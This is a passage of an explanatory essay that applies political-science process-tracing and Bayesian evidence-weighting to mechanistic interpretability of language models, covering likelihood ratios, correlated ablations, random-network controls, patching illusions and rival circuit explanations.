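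Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories, because evidence differs in degree and the ratio already expresses that. They point out that Andrew Bennett's numerical example of a smoking gun uses probabilities of 20% and 5%, which amount to only 6 decibels. Even the doubly decisive test in the table falls short of their own standard of 30 decibels.

### Weight against which rival?

Fairfield and Charman apply the method to a Chilean tax reform. In 2005 the right-wing opposition agreed to abolish a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the right's presidential candidate had blamed the government for inequality during the campaign, and the president responded by publicly challenging the opposition to support the reform. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another is that the right's wealthy supporters no longer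 owned many assets that qualified for the subsidy.

Informants from the governing coalition said it had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman rate this evidence at 30 decibels against the party-system explanation, because the same party system had failed to produce consensus on every earlier occasion. They rate it at only 3 decibels against the explanation about assets, because a gradual decline in assets could also have ended the resistance in 2005.

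Evidence has weight only for one explanation against another. The name movers' copying scores may be strong evidence against the claim that these heads copy nothing, but they provide about 0 decibels of evidence against the claim that the heads copy words of every kind.

The prior odds also need a justification. Bennett analysed Tannenwald's research on nuclear weapons this way and gave the taboo explanation a prior probability of 40%, leaving 60% for its two rivals, although he wrote that all three seemed equally plausible at first. Fairfield and Charman reply that each should then have started at one third. When readers are likely to disagree about the priors, they suggest reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors. This would suit circuit papers, whose readers differ widely in how likely they think a tidy mechanism is.

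### The dispute over the numbers

Fairfield and Charman acknowledge most of the practical difficulties. A physicist can usually derive the probability of a measurement from a theory of the instrument, but a political scientist has no such theory for an interview, so they warn that putting numbers on an ambiguous judgment can give it "false precision". Their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They found that a day or two of intensive training was not enough to teach the method, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it improved.

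Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, criticised the method more severely, arguing that its advocates had not given researchers clear enough instructions or warned them what happens when an error goes unnoticed. A researcher who believes in an explanation will tend to rate the supporting evidence as strong. The formula then multiplies these generous ratings together, which can produce far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

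Zaks objected to the requirement that explanations exclude one another, because real causes often work together. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied that Zaks had misunderstood several points, including this one. They argued that causes can work together while hypotheses about them remain exclusive. If there are two murder suspects, Adam and Bertrand, then "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Bertrand lured the victim and Adam struck" are three hypotheses, and at most one can be true. Bennett and colleagues also compared the hypotheses in words, without assigning a number to every probability.

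In a rejoinder, Zaks tried to solve the murder with numbers, following their reasoning where possible. Each hypothesis started with a probability of one third.

| Evidence | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Receipts put Bertrand at a restaurant in another area | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand's voicemail had asked the victim to go near the scene | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
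| Posterior probability | 7.7% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

Several of these probabilities were hard to choose. If Adam acted alone, the chance of finding Bertrand's receipts is the chance that Bertrand went out for dim sum that evening. If Bertrand was the killer, that chance depends on whether he thought to lend someone his credit card. The calculation gave a 92% probability of a conspiracy, although nothing connected the two suspects to each other or either of them to the killing.

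The example is a good warning, but the ratings are only partly to blame. The car and the receipts are equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so the evidence favors a conspiracy over Adam acting alone only because the voicemail is 12 times as probable under a conspiracy. The equal priors also contribute, because they make an elaborate plot as likely as an ordinary murder. If the plot started at a tenth of the probability of either simpler story, the same evidence would leave it at 54%. An advocate could fairly say that the numbers made this mistake easy to find. Zaks could answer that someone still has to look for it, and that the reviewers of a political science article usually know more about its subject than about Bayesian statistics.

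Circuit analysts run a similar risk with priors. A detailed account of 26 heads in seven groups should start with a lower probability than the vaguer claim that the model somehow detects repeated names.

### P-values for a single case

Other methodologists have tried to calculate the numbers without asking anyone to rate the evidence. *Experimental reasoning in process tracing* (López and Bowers, 2025) starts from the p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least as favourable to a theory if a rival were true. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea with the example of a colleague who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone guessing would identify all four milk-first cups 1 time in 70, or 1.4%.

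Historians can't put events in random order, so López and Bowers use an imaginary urn. Suppose a researcher has two interviews that support a theory and no evidence for the rival. They assume the urn contains these two interviews and three unseen pieces of evidence that fit the rival. Only one of the ten ways to draw two items from these five gives both interviews, so the p-value is 0.10. López and Bowers give the rival a majority of one because this produces the largest p-value. With ten unseen pieces of evidence instead of three, the p-value would fall to 0.015.

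By the same formula, three supporting results and none against give a p-value of 1 in 35, or about 0.03. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so a circuit analyst could claim statistical significance after three favourable ablations. The threshold means much less here than it did for Fisher, because he shuffled the cups, while the evidence here isn't randomly selected. A researcher who interviewed only people likely to agree with the theory would get the same p-value as one who searched fairly. This bias can't be detected from the p-value alone, but López and Bowers include a way to check how much it would matter.

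### Counting the evidence instead of rating it

A year later, the same two methodologists and a third colleague returned to Bayesian odds in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026). They imagine a researcher studying how democracy collapsed in some country. One explanation is that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power to keep the left out. The rival is that weak institutions failed to stop him. The researcher has twelve pieces of evidence. Nine support the elite explanation, including a secret memo that describes the elites' plan, and three support the rival.

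The researcher gives each ordinary piece of evidence a ratio of 5 in favour of the side it supports, and gives the memo a ratio of 50:

5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250

A sceptical colleague thinks that ordinary evidence deserves a ratio of only 1.5, and the memo a ratio of 2:

1.5⁸ × 2 × (1/1.5)³ ≈ 15.2

Two readers of the same documents agree about which side each document supports. One is almost certain, at 156,250 to 1, while the other, starting from even odds, sees about a 6% chance of being wrong.

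López and colleagues therefore use only the count, on which the two agree. They imagine the pool of all the evidence that the researcher could have found, and call the share that favours the elite explanation θ. If that explanation is right, they assume, θ is more than one half, and if the rival is right, θ is one half or less. For a given θ, the probability of finding nine favourable pieces out of twelve is:

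220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

This is about 0.24 when θ is 0.7 and about 0.001 when θ is 0.3. Neither explanation specifies an exact θ, so they average the probability over the whole range that each explanation allows. The average is 0.147 for the elite explanation and 0.0071 for the rival, a ratio of 20.7. They call this the uniform-weights Bayes factor, a Bayes factor being the likelihood ratio for all the evidence together. (It also equals the odds that thirteen tosses of a fair coin give nine heads or fewer, which are 7,814 to 378.)

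A defender of the rival could object that the average includes values near zero, which make nine out of twelve almost impossible. The worst-case Bayes factor avoids this by using only the rival's most favourable value, one half. The probability of nine out of twelve under the rival then rises to 0.0537, and the ratio falls to 2.7. López and colleagues propose setting the rival aside only if the uniform-weights Bayes factor is at least 20 and the worst-case one is above 1.

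Nine pieces of evidence for the elite explanation against three for the rival only just meet this standard. If a critic persuades the researcher that one of the nine favours the rival, the uniform-weights figure drops to 6.5. The verdict also changes if the search was 1% more likely to find a given piece of evidence for the elite explanation than one for the rival. Counting the memo as ten ordinary pieces of evidence makes the conclusion much more secure. The range becomes 143 to 2,337, and the search would have to be biased towards the elite explanation by a factor of 2.33 to change the verdict.

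### Six published studies

López and colleagues tried the method on six political science articles. They had two AI agents code the evidence in each article, one charitable to the author's explanation and one sceptical of it, and counted only the items both agreed on. Then they checked the coding by hand. The table's last column gives the smallest bias in the search that would reverse the verdict.

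| Subject of the article | For and against | Worst case | Uniform weights | Bias that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Wikipedia became reliable | 12–0 | 630 | 8,191 | 5.49 |
| Mass killings in 1960s Indonesia | 14–3 | 21.3 | 264 | 1.74 |
| Latin America's generous migration laws | 11–2 | 14.9 | 154 | 1.70 |
| The rise of a Catholic party in Prussia | 8–2 | 4.0 | 29.6 | 1.14 |
| Peaceful land reform in Scandinavia | 9–3 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 1.01 |
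| Norway's 2019 benefits reform | 7–4 | 0.83 | 4.2 | – |
| Norway, with one letter counted as ten pieces | 16–4 | 20.5 | 277 | 1.67 |

Five of the six explanations met the standard on the counts alone. The exception, the Norwegian study by Tommaso Pavone and Øyvind Stiansen, was also the only one with a smoking gun, a letter in which policymakers stated that they had changed the policy because of the threat of judicial review. Its explanation met the standard when López and colleagues counted the letter as five ordinary pieces of evidence, and by a wider margin when they counted it as ten.

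López and colleagues conclude that most of the studies could withstand significant bias. The last column seems less reassuring, because only the Wikipedia study would withstand a search that was twice as likely to find supporting evidence. A bias of that size is easy to imagine, since researchers naturally print more of the evidence that supports their argument. The coding also discards a lot of evidence. For Maayan Mor's Prussian study, the two agents disagreed about 14 of the 24 items, so the verdict rests on the other ten.

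A deeper problem is the assumption that a true explanation has most of the evidence on its side. In "Silver Blaze", Fitzroy Simpson had been near the stable and carried a possible weapon, but a clue about curried mutton pointed the other way. If the three clues count equally, they favour Simpson's guilt by 2.2 to 1, even though the curry rules him out. Fairfield and Charman quote Leibniz's advice to weigh evidence rather than count it, and hoop tests are a good reason to follow it. López and colleagues let a researcher give an important item extra weight, but this brings back the judgment that counting was supposed to avoid. A critic can easily vary that weight, though, which is probably the method's main advantage.

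To count evidence, an analyst must also decide what one piece of evidence is. Ablating three heads on the same prompts could count as one observation or three. That choice can change the verdict in the counting model, but it doesn't affect the total under Fairfield and Charman's rule as long as the researcher rates each part of the evidence in light of the others.

### Measuring the ratio

Circuit analysts can measure how often a result occurs when the explanation is false. They can run the same test on heads that do something else, or on a network with random weights. Historians mostly lack this option. Fairfield, for example, can't observe many versions of Chile in which the president never made the challenge.

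*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports one such measurement, though not in these terms. Complicated alignment maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models, so a perfect score from such a map has a likelihood ratio of about 1, or about 0 decibels of evidence.

The indirect-object study compares the name movers' copying scores with an average head's, which is close to what a likelihood ratio requires. But the ratio depends on how many heads that do not copy names would still score as highly as the name movers, and an average doesn't show this. Reporting all 144 scores would help, though someone would still have to use other evidence to decide which heads are the non-copiers.

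This answers part of Zaks's criticism, because analysts don't have to invent a number they can measure by experiment. But it works only for rivals they can build or sample. Random heads and untrained networks are convenient comparisons, but the most serious rival may be something else.

### When three results are worth one

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each result is independent of the others under both explanations. If not, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

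combined ratio = ratio for the first result × ratio for the second, given the first

Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a story in December that resembles one printed in a newspaper in May. The interview could not have influenced the newspaper, but hearing the story makes the article less surprising, because the informant may have read it. In the Chilean study, a finance ministry official and the former president both said that the public challenge had forced the right to give in. The two had probably discussed the matter and shared an interest in this version of events, so Fairfield and Charman treated their statements as a single piece of evidence worth 10 decibels. Counting each statement at 10 decibels would have raised the likelihood ratio from 10 to 100.

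Even slight dependence matters in the counting model. López and colleagues found that with nine favourable items and three unfavourable ones, the uniform-weights figure falls from 20.7 to 13.8 if every pair of items has a correlation of 0.02, to 5.5 at 0.10, and to 2.2 at 0.30. Correlated items tend to fall on the same side, so a lopsided count is less surprising. If the pool is evenly split, a researcher who draws twelve items will find nine or more favourable 7.3% of the time when the items are independent, and 29.3% of the time when the correlation is 0.30.

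The same thing can happen with ablations. In an invented example, an analyst claims that a certain head supplies the name in a sentence, and ablates it on three batches of prompts. The model's answers get much worse each time. The rival explanation is that the head is irrelevant, and that replacing its output with average activations happens to disrupt the model. Suppose each result is certain if the analyst's claim is true and has a one in five chance if the rival explanation is true. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 5.

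If the three batches use different templates and different replacement activations, a disruption in one may be little evidence of disruption in the others. If the results are fully independent, the probability of all three under the rival explanation is 1 in 125. But if all the batches use the same template and the same average activation, one unsuitable average would disrupt all three, so the probability under the rival explanation is 1 in 5, the same as for one result.

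| How the three results are related | Ratios | Combined ratio | Weight | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 | 21 dB | 99% |
| Under the rival, each further result has an 80% chance after the first | 5 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 7.8 | 9 dB | 89% |
| Under the rival, the first result guarantees the others | 5 × 1 × 1 | 5 | 7 dB | 83% |

In the middle row, the two repetitions together add only 2 decibels. A different experiment with a ratio of just 3 would add about 5 decibels if it were independent of the first. The analyst would therefore learn more by changing the method than by running another batch.

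Circuit papers seem particularly vulnerable to this mistake. The reasons come from how analysts design their experiments, and not from any measurement of how strongly published results depend on one another. Experiments on a network are cheap, so an analyst can produce hundreds of similar results in an afternoon, whereas a historian has to find each new document. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100,000 prompts, but they generated all of them from 15 templates. Statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent measurements that N correlated ones are worth:

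effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With an invented correlation of 0.02 between prompts, 100,000 prompts are worth about 50 independent ones, and a million would be worth no more.

Experiments often share tools as well as prompts. Every attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on the same transcoder, so if the transcoder represents a concept badly, graphs for many prompts could contain the same error. One experiment also often determines what the next one tests. If an analyst selects heads because patching them changed the answer, ablating those heads on the same prompts was already likely to change it too. The ablation may still be worth reporting, but its ratio should be much lower than if the analyst had chosen the heads some other way.

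Whether two results are independent depends on the rival explanation as well as the experiments. Wang and colleagues found that the name mover heads affect the output when patched, attend to the correct name and score highly on the copying test. If the rival explanation is that the replacement activations disrupted the model, the other two results are a useful check on the patching, because neither experiment replaces activations. If the rival explanation is that these heads copy words of every kind, all three results are to be expected, since all three experiments used only names. Together they then provide about 0 decibels of evidence, and only the experiment on random tokens bears on the question.

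## Which rival explanations must a circuit claim rule out?

Process tracers test an explanation against named rivals, not only against chance. Ricks and Liu describe a "three-cornered fight" between the observations, the main theory and at least one alternative, and they ask researchers to plan how to look for evidence on each explanation. Chance is usually easier to rule out than a named rival, because outscoring random circuits is not evidence against a rival that predicts the same score.

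Researchers also need to consider rival explanations early. TASO, a British organisation that studies access to higher education, advises in its *Process tracing briefing* being equally tough on every hypothesis. Researchers can dismiss a weak rival quickly, but they shouldn't investigate one favourite first and bring in others only when something doesn't fit. If a mentoring scheme improves students' results and the evaluators measure only self-confidence, they may never find out that the scheme worked in another way, for instance by convincing students that they could handle particular tasks.

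### When evidence for one explanation counts against another

Strong evidence for the main explanation may not rule out even a well-chosen rival, because both can be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science, although process-tracing guidance at the time dealt explicitly only with those. Zaks distinguishes four ways two explanations can be related. The circuit examples in this table are new.

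| Relation | Meaning | Circuit example | Effect of evidence for one on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | They can't both be true | Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" before it began the line, or only when it reached the last word | Counts against it |
| Coincident | Each contributes independently | Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, and also through a memorised link from Dallas | None by itself |
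| Congruent | They interact to produce the outcome | S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and the name movers copy the name | Usually small |
| Inclusive | One extends the other | GPT-2 discards repeated names, or it does this and also has a way to choose when both names are repeated | None, unless the two predict different results |

According to Collier, confirming one of two coincident explanations does not test the other. The California experiment showed that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step. This route and the memorised link are coincident, and the attribution graph contained both. An analyst who treated the memorised link as an exclusive rival would wrongly conclude that the experiment had eliminated it.

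Zaks also re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Africa. The same evidence supported new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once Zaks considered how the explanations were related.

Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, prefer to reword the hypotheses until they exclude one another, as they did with the two murder suspects. They also consider mass protest against dictatorships, which might depend on independent religious and nationalist leaders, on stolen elections, or on some combination. A claim that elections "matter too" is too vague to test, so they specify how the two causes might combine. Protest might require both causes. It might require only the leaders, but grow larger after a stolen election. Or each cause might add to it independently.

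The same exercise helps with Haiku. Each row below gives a different hypothesis about how the model produces "Austin" and the effect it predicts on the model's preference for that word.

| Hypothesis | Texas route blocked | Memorised link blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Texas route matters | Preference lost | No change |
| Only the memorised link matters | No change | Preference lost |
| The two add together | Part lost | Part lost |
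| The model needs both | Preference lost | Preference lost |

The predictions assume that nothing else compensates for the blocked route, and an analyst would have to check that assumption. The California experiment shows that the Texas route can determine the answer, but it doesn't fill in the last column.

Bennett and colleagues also argue that Zaks's formula for congruent explanations contradicts itself:

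chance of a clue if both are true = 1 − (chance of no clue under one × chance of no clue under the other)

Suppose a clue has a 60% chance of appearing under a narrow explanation and a 70% chance under a broader one that includes it. The formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. But whenever the broader explanation is true, the narrower one is true too, so the correct figure is 70%. This objection works only if an inclusive pair also counts as congruent. Bennett and colleagues assume it does, but Collier, in a 2019 addendum, lists inclusive and congruent as separate relations.

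Both sides agree that researchers have to work out how their explanations are related before they interpret the evidence, and this matters more to a circuit analyst than the formula does. Zaks's categories help an analyst notice that two explanations may both be true. The analyst can then reword them as distinct combinations to see which experiment would tell those combinations apart.

### Structure in a random network

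In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situation. Because the fish was dead, these findings were clearly false positives. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

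Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for studying neural networks can produce false findings, like the apparent brain activity that a scan once detected in a dead salmon. They gave BERT, a language model from Google, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. Then they ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the token vectors for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences held out from its training with some success.

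Multiple testing is probably not the whole explanation, because a pattern found by chance should disappear on held-out sentences. A random network still preserves information about its input. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different vectors, so a probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network never learned to.

Other methods have failed similar checks. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which saliency maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised a network's weights. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. The complicated alignment maps showed that interventions alone don't solve the problem.

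The obvious control is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. A standard formula then gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network outscores all of 99 random ones, p is 1/100. The comparison also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a probe is right 82% of the time on the trained network and 70% of the time on the average random one. Training then accounts for 12 percentage points, while a comparison with guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would suggest 32. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probing, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

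They call this "a very low bar". The control is also hard to apply to some circuit claims. A network with random weights has no systematic preference for the indirect object, so its average logit difference should be close to zero, and a faithfulness score that divides by that difference is meaningless. The control is more useful for testing feature labels. An analyst could mix features from the trained network with features from a random one and ask someone to label them without knowing which network each came from. If the labels are equally convincing for both, they are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

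A more demanding control would be a network that has learned much about language but not the behaviour in question. Partly trained models come close. An analyst could look for name movers in a Pythia checkpoint saved shortly before the model began to master the indirect-object task. If the same heads already scored as highly on the copying test as they do later, their ability to copy names couldn't by itself explain why the later model succeeds.

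### A patch that works through a dormant route

"Pathway exclusivity" is Lin and Liu's term for the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this assumption can fail in subspace patching, which copies only part of a component's activations, usually the part along one direction.

A made-up component with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first, the landmark number, is 1 when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it mentions the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second, the idle number, is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Later layers read it and add four times its value to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". On ordinary prompts, the component therefore contributes nothing to the answer, and the model must get its information about the landmark from somewhere else.

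Now suppose the analyst patches the Colosseum run along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. The two prompts differ along this direction because their landmark numbers differ. Removing that difference requires moving the activations along the diagonal, which also raises the idle number.

| Part copied from the Eiffel Tower run | Landmark number | Idle number | Change in logit difference |
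|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmark number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle number | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the part along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | +4 |

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the diagonal patch restores 4/6, or 67%, of the preference for "Paris". The analyst would naturally conclude that the model stores the landmark along the diagonal. A computer search would lead to the same conclusion, because the diagonal has the largest effect of any direction in this component. The false rule about women and plural verbs, from *Parasite Features*, works in much the same way.

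Patching the whole component is a quick way to test for the illusion. In the example, this has no effect, which would be very odd if part of the component really carried the answer. The test isn't conclusive in a real network, because another part of the same component might have the opposite effect and cancel a real one.

A more direct test is to measure the part of the direction that later layers read, using unpatched prompts. If its value is the same whether the prompt mentions Paris or Rome, it can't determine which city the model names. If the value differs, and copying that part alone changes the answer, the dormant-route explanation becomes much less plausible. But in a large network with many nonlinear steps, it can be hard to work out exactly what later layers read.

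### Labels that depend on the data

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that individual neurons in BERT can falsely appear to encode a concept. An analyst's choice of text could create this illusion. Suppose a neuron responds to years written in digits, such as 1942. An analyst runs film reviews through the model and reads the twenty that activate the neuron most. Reviewers tend to give a year when they discuss older films, so the analyst labels it an "old films" neuron. A colleague who uses company reports labels the same neuron "annual results". Both labels fit the examples each analyst read, and reading more film reviews would only make the first analyst more confident.

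The analyst can separate the explanations by testing the neuron on text for which they predict different responses. This could be a review of an old film that gives no year, and a review of a new film that happens to mention 1942. An "old films" neuron should respond only to the first review, and a neuron for years only to the second. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend counterfactual inputs of this kind, along with text from sources not used in the original analysis. They also recommend testing on random or complete samples of the data and reporting the cases that don't fit.

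A label can also be too broad. Lan and colleagues advise analysts to measure recall, the share of relevant cases in which a feature activates. Suppose a feature labelled "American states" activates on 100 passages, 95 of which mention a state. If the collection contains 135 passages that mention a state, the feature has missed 40 of them, so its recall is only about 70% even though its precision is 95%. An analyst who reads only the passages on which the feature activates won't see those misses. One possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature, perhaps one for Texas, activates in place of the general one on some passages.

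The data can mislead an analyst about a whole circuit in the same way. For instance, the three-step procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed fails when both names are repeated. An analyst can honestly limit the claim to the original kind of sentence, but the narrower claim no longer explains how the model chooses between names in general.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Some rival explanations survive because they predict the same results as the claim in every experiment the analyst has run. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many of them in very small networks. Méloux and colleagues think this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, is the common cause of most failures in the field. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't work out what they are by checking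 the sum more carefully.

To apply the idea to networks, Méloux and colleagues ask the analyst to specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. Each explanation then has a score:

average error = mean gap, over all the questions, between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore.

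Redundant components make this unlikely when the only question is whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. If heads A and B can each supply the right name alone, circuits with A, B or both will all pass. With n such heads, 2ⁿ − 1 different circuits pass, so ten heads give 1,023. Asking more questions helps, as this table shows. Each row gives the answers that one explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Intact model | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
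|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A can supply the name | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Only B can supply the name | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A and B both supply it all the time | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A supplies it, and B takes over when A is missing | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

Removing each head in turn would identify either single-head explanation. No combination of removals can show whether both heads work all the time or B is only a backup, so the analyst has to measure what B contributes while A is still working. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads contributed something in the intact model and much more after the name movers were removed, so neither explanation is quite right.

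Zaks's typology removes part of the problem by classing "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" as coincident explanations. Both are true of a model with two redundant heads, and they conflict only if the analyst claims that one of them is *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish the effect of patching a component from the claim that the mechanism is located there. The effect is a definite quantity that an experiment can measure, but the same experiment can't establish the mechanism's location when other routes exist.

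Algorithms can be equally hard to tell apart. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might have separate detectors for the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two algorithms give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so their outputs can't distinguish them, but interventions might. Disabling the "at least one" check should make the answer wrong for both patterns, while disabling one detector should make it wrong for only one. Researchers have disagreed in print over a much harder case of this kind, in networks trained on group multiplication.

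Méloux and colleagues suggest that analysts report a probability for each explanation instead of naming a single winner. If two explanations predict every result equally well, the odds between them stay the same, so reporting the odds would show that even many results had not helped to choose between them. They also suggest choosing the next experiment by how much it would reduce the uncertainty. In the table above, an analyst who has already removed A and B separately would learn nothing about backups by removing each again on new prompts.

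Requiring a unique explanation is risky because an analyst can get one by allowing very few candidates. If only circuits with a single head are allowed, one of them will probably have the lowest error, even in a model that uses twenty heads. Méloux and colleagues recognise that too small a class of explanations will contain no good ones, while too large a class will contain many that fit equally well. The best explanation may also be too complicated to understand, because people can follow only a handful of interacting parts.

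### Rivals nobody has thought of yet

An analyst can test only the rivals that someone has thought of, so Olah and Jermyn's argument that a young field may not have thought of the right theory yet is a serious objection to fixing a list in advance. The objection applies less to the rivals above, because most of them concern faults in the experiment, which an analyst can suspect without knowing the right theory of the mechanism.

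For rivals that do concern the mechanism, process tracers accept that researchers will revise their hypotheses during a study. Ricks and Liu, for example, expect researchers to return to their initial hypotheses as evidence comes in. Process tracers disagree about whether to report these revisions. The political scientist Sean Yom argued in 2015 that researchers should, for example when new information forced them to rethink a causal mechanism. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, see little benefit in reporting when a researcher thought of each idea.

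Their example is the question of why Peru never developed an effective state. One hypothesis is that mineral wealth made it unnecessary to collect taxes. Another is that Peru lacked the threat of war, which gives governments a reason to build an administration. Peru faced persistent military threats, which is evidence against the second hypothesis. The researcher then reads that during the Chilean invasion in the 1880s, landowners who relied on semi-servile labour collaborated with the occupiers because they feared armed peasants. This suggests a third hypothesis, that such landowners resisted a strong central state because they feared losing control of their workers.

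The usual advice is that the researcher now needs new evidence to test the third hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman disagree. They would assign prior odds to all three hypotheses as if the researcher had not yet seen the evidence, and then weigh all of it, including the story that suggested the third hypothesis. The order in which people learn the evidence should not change their conclusions, and the landowners' behaviour would be very surprising under either of the older hypotheses no matter when the researcher read about it.

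This seems to let researchers fit an explanation to whatever they find. Fairfield and Charman reply that an explanation devised after seeing the evidence is not necessarily contrived, and that contrived ones get lower prior odds. Suppose a stranger shuffles a pack of cards and you draw the six of spades. If the pack is ordinary, the chance of this was 1 in 52. If the stranger is a magician with a trick pack that forces the six of spades, it was close to certain. But before the draw you had no reason to expect that card over the other 51, so the hypothesis that the pack forces the six of spades gets only 1/52 of the prior probability of a trick. This lower prior cancels the advantage of having predicted the card, so the draw is no evidence of a trick.

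A circuit analyst who picks out three important heads after testing all 144 in GPT-2 small should apply a similar penalty. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads from 144. If the analyst had no earlier reason to favour these three, the claim that they perform the task is initially 487,344 times less probable than the claim that some three heads do. In Fairfield and Charman's units, this is a penalty of 57 decibels, almost twice what they regard as decisive. Good patching results can overcome it, since the same experiments also count against the other sets of three, but an analyst who leaves out the penalty will overstate the support for the claim.

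Fairfield and Charman also think that predicting evidence in advance is often futile. A researcher who suspects that a government cut taxes to stimulate demand, as the economist John Maynard Keynes recommended, might predict that cabinet records will mention Keynesian ideas prominently. Either a finance minister's explanation of the policy or ministers' jokes about Keynesian economics could fulfil this prediction, but only the explanation would support the hypothesis. They add that a researcher with a list of expected evidence may look harder for the items that favour a pet theory.

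Much of this is persuasive for archival research, but a planned ablation usually produces a number, so circuit analysts can say in advance what a high or low value would mean. They may also run hundreds of experiments and publish only a few. Readers can correct a biased interpretation of evidence they can see, but they can't account for failed experiments that nobody reports. Fairfield and Charman's own rule requires using all the relevant evidence, which would include those failures.

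Fairfield and Charman also limit their argument to Bayesian reasoning, and accept that conventional significance tests require researchers to test a hypothesis on different data from the data that suggested it. A circuit paper that relies on p-values must therefore still keep the two apart. This is easy for a circuit analyst, because a computer can generate new prompts in seconds, whereas a historian of nineteenth-century Peru has only one course of events to study. Redwood Research, for example, scored its revised account of induction heads on the same kind of text that had guided the revisions. Under their method, Fairfield and Charman would count that score in full and penalise the revised account for its extra complexity. They concede that the size of such a penalty is hard to judge, so it would be simpler to score the account again on a different kind of text.

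## Would a second analyst reach the same conclusion?

Two teams trained the same kind of small neural network on the same mathematical task, studied its weights, and published different explanations of how it worked. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that it works by elimination. Both papers passed peer review, and Lan and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for the field to develop auditing standards.

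### Two explanations of one network

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one equivalent to doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer of neurons, each of which adds a number for the first input to a number for the second and sets any negative total to zero. It then outputs a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

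Chughtai and colleagues represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then checks every possible answer by multiplying the product by the matrix that undoes that answer and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. If the answer is right, undoing it puts every card back where it started. For the four-by-four matrices that their main network used, the diagonal sum is one less than the number of cards back in place, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two cards exchanged scores 2.

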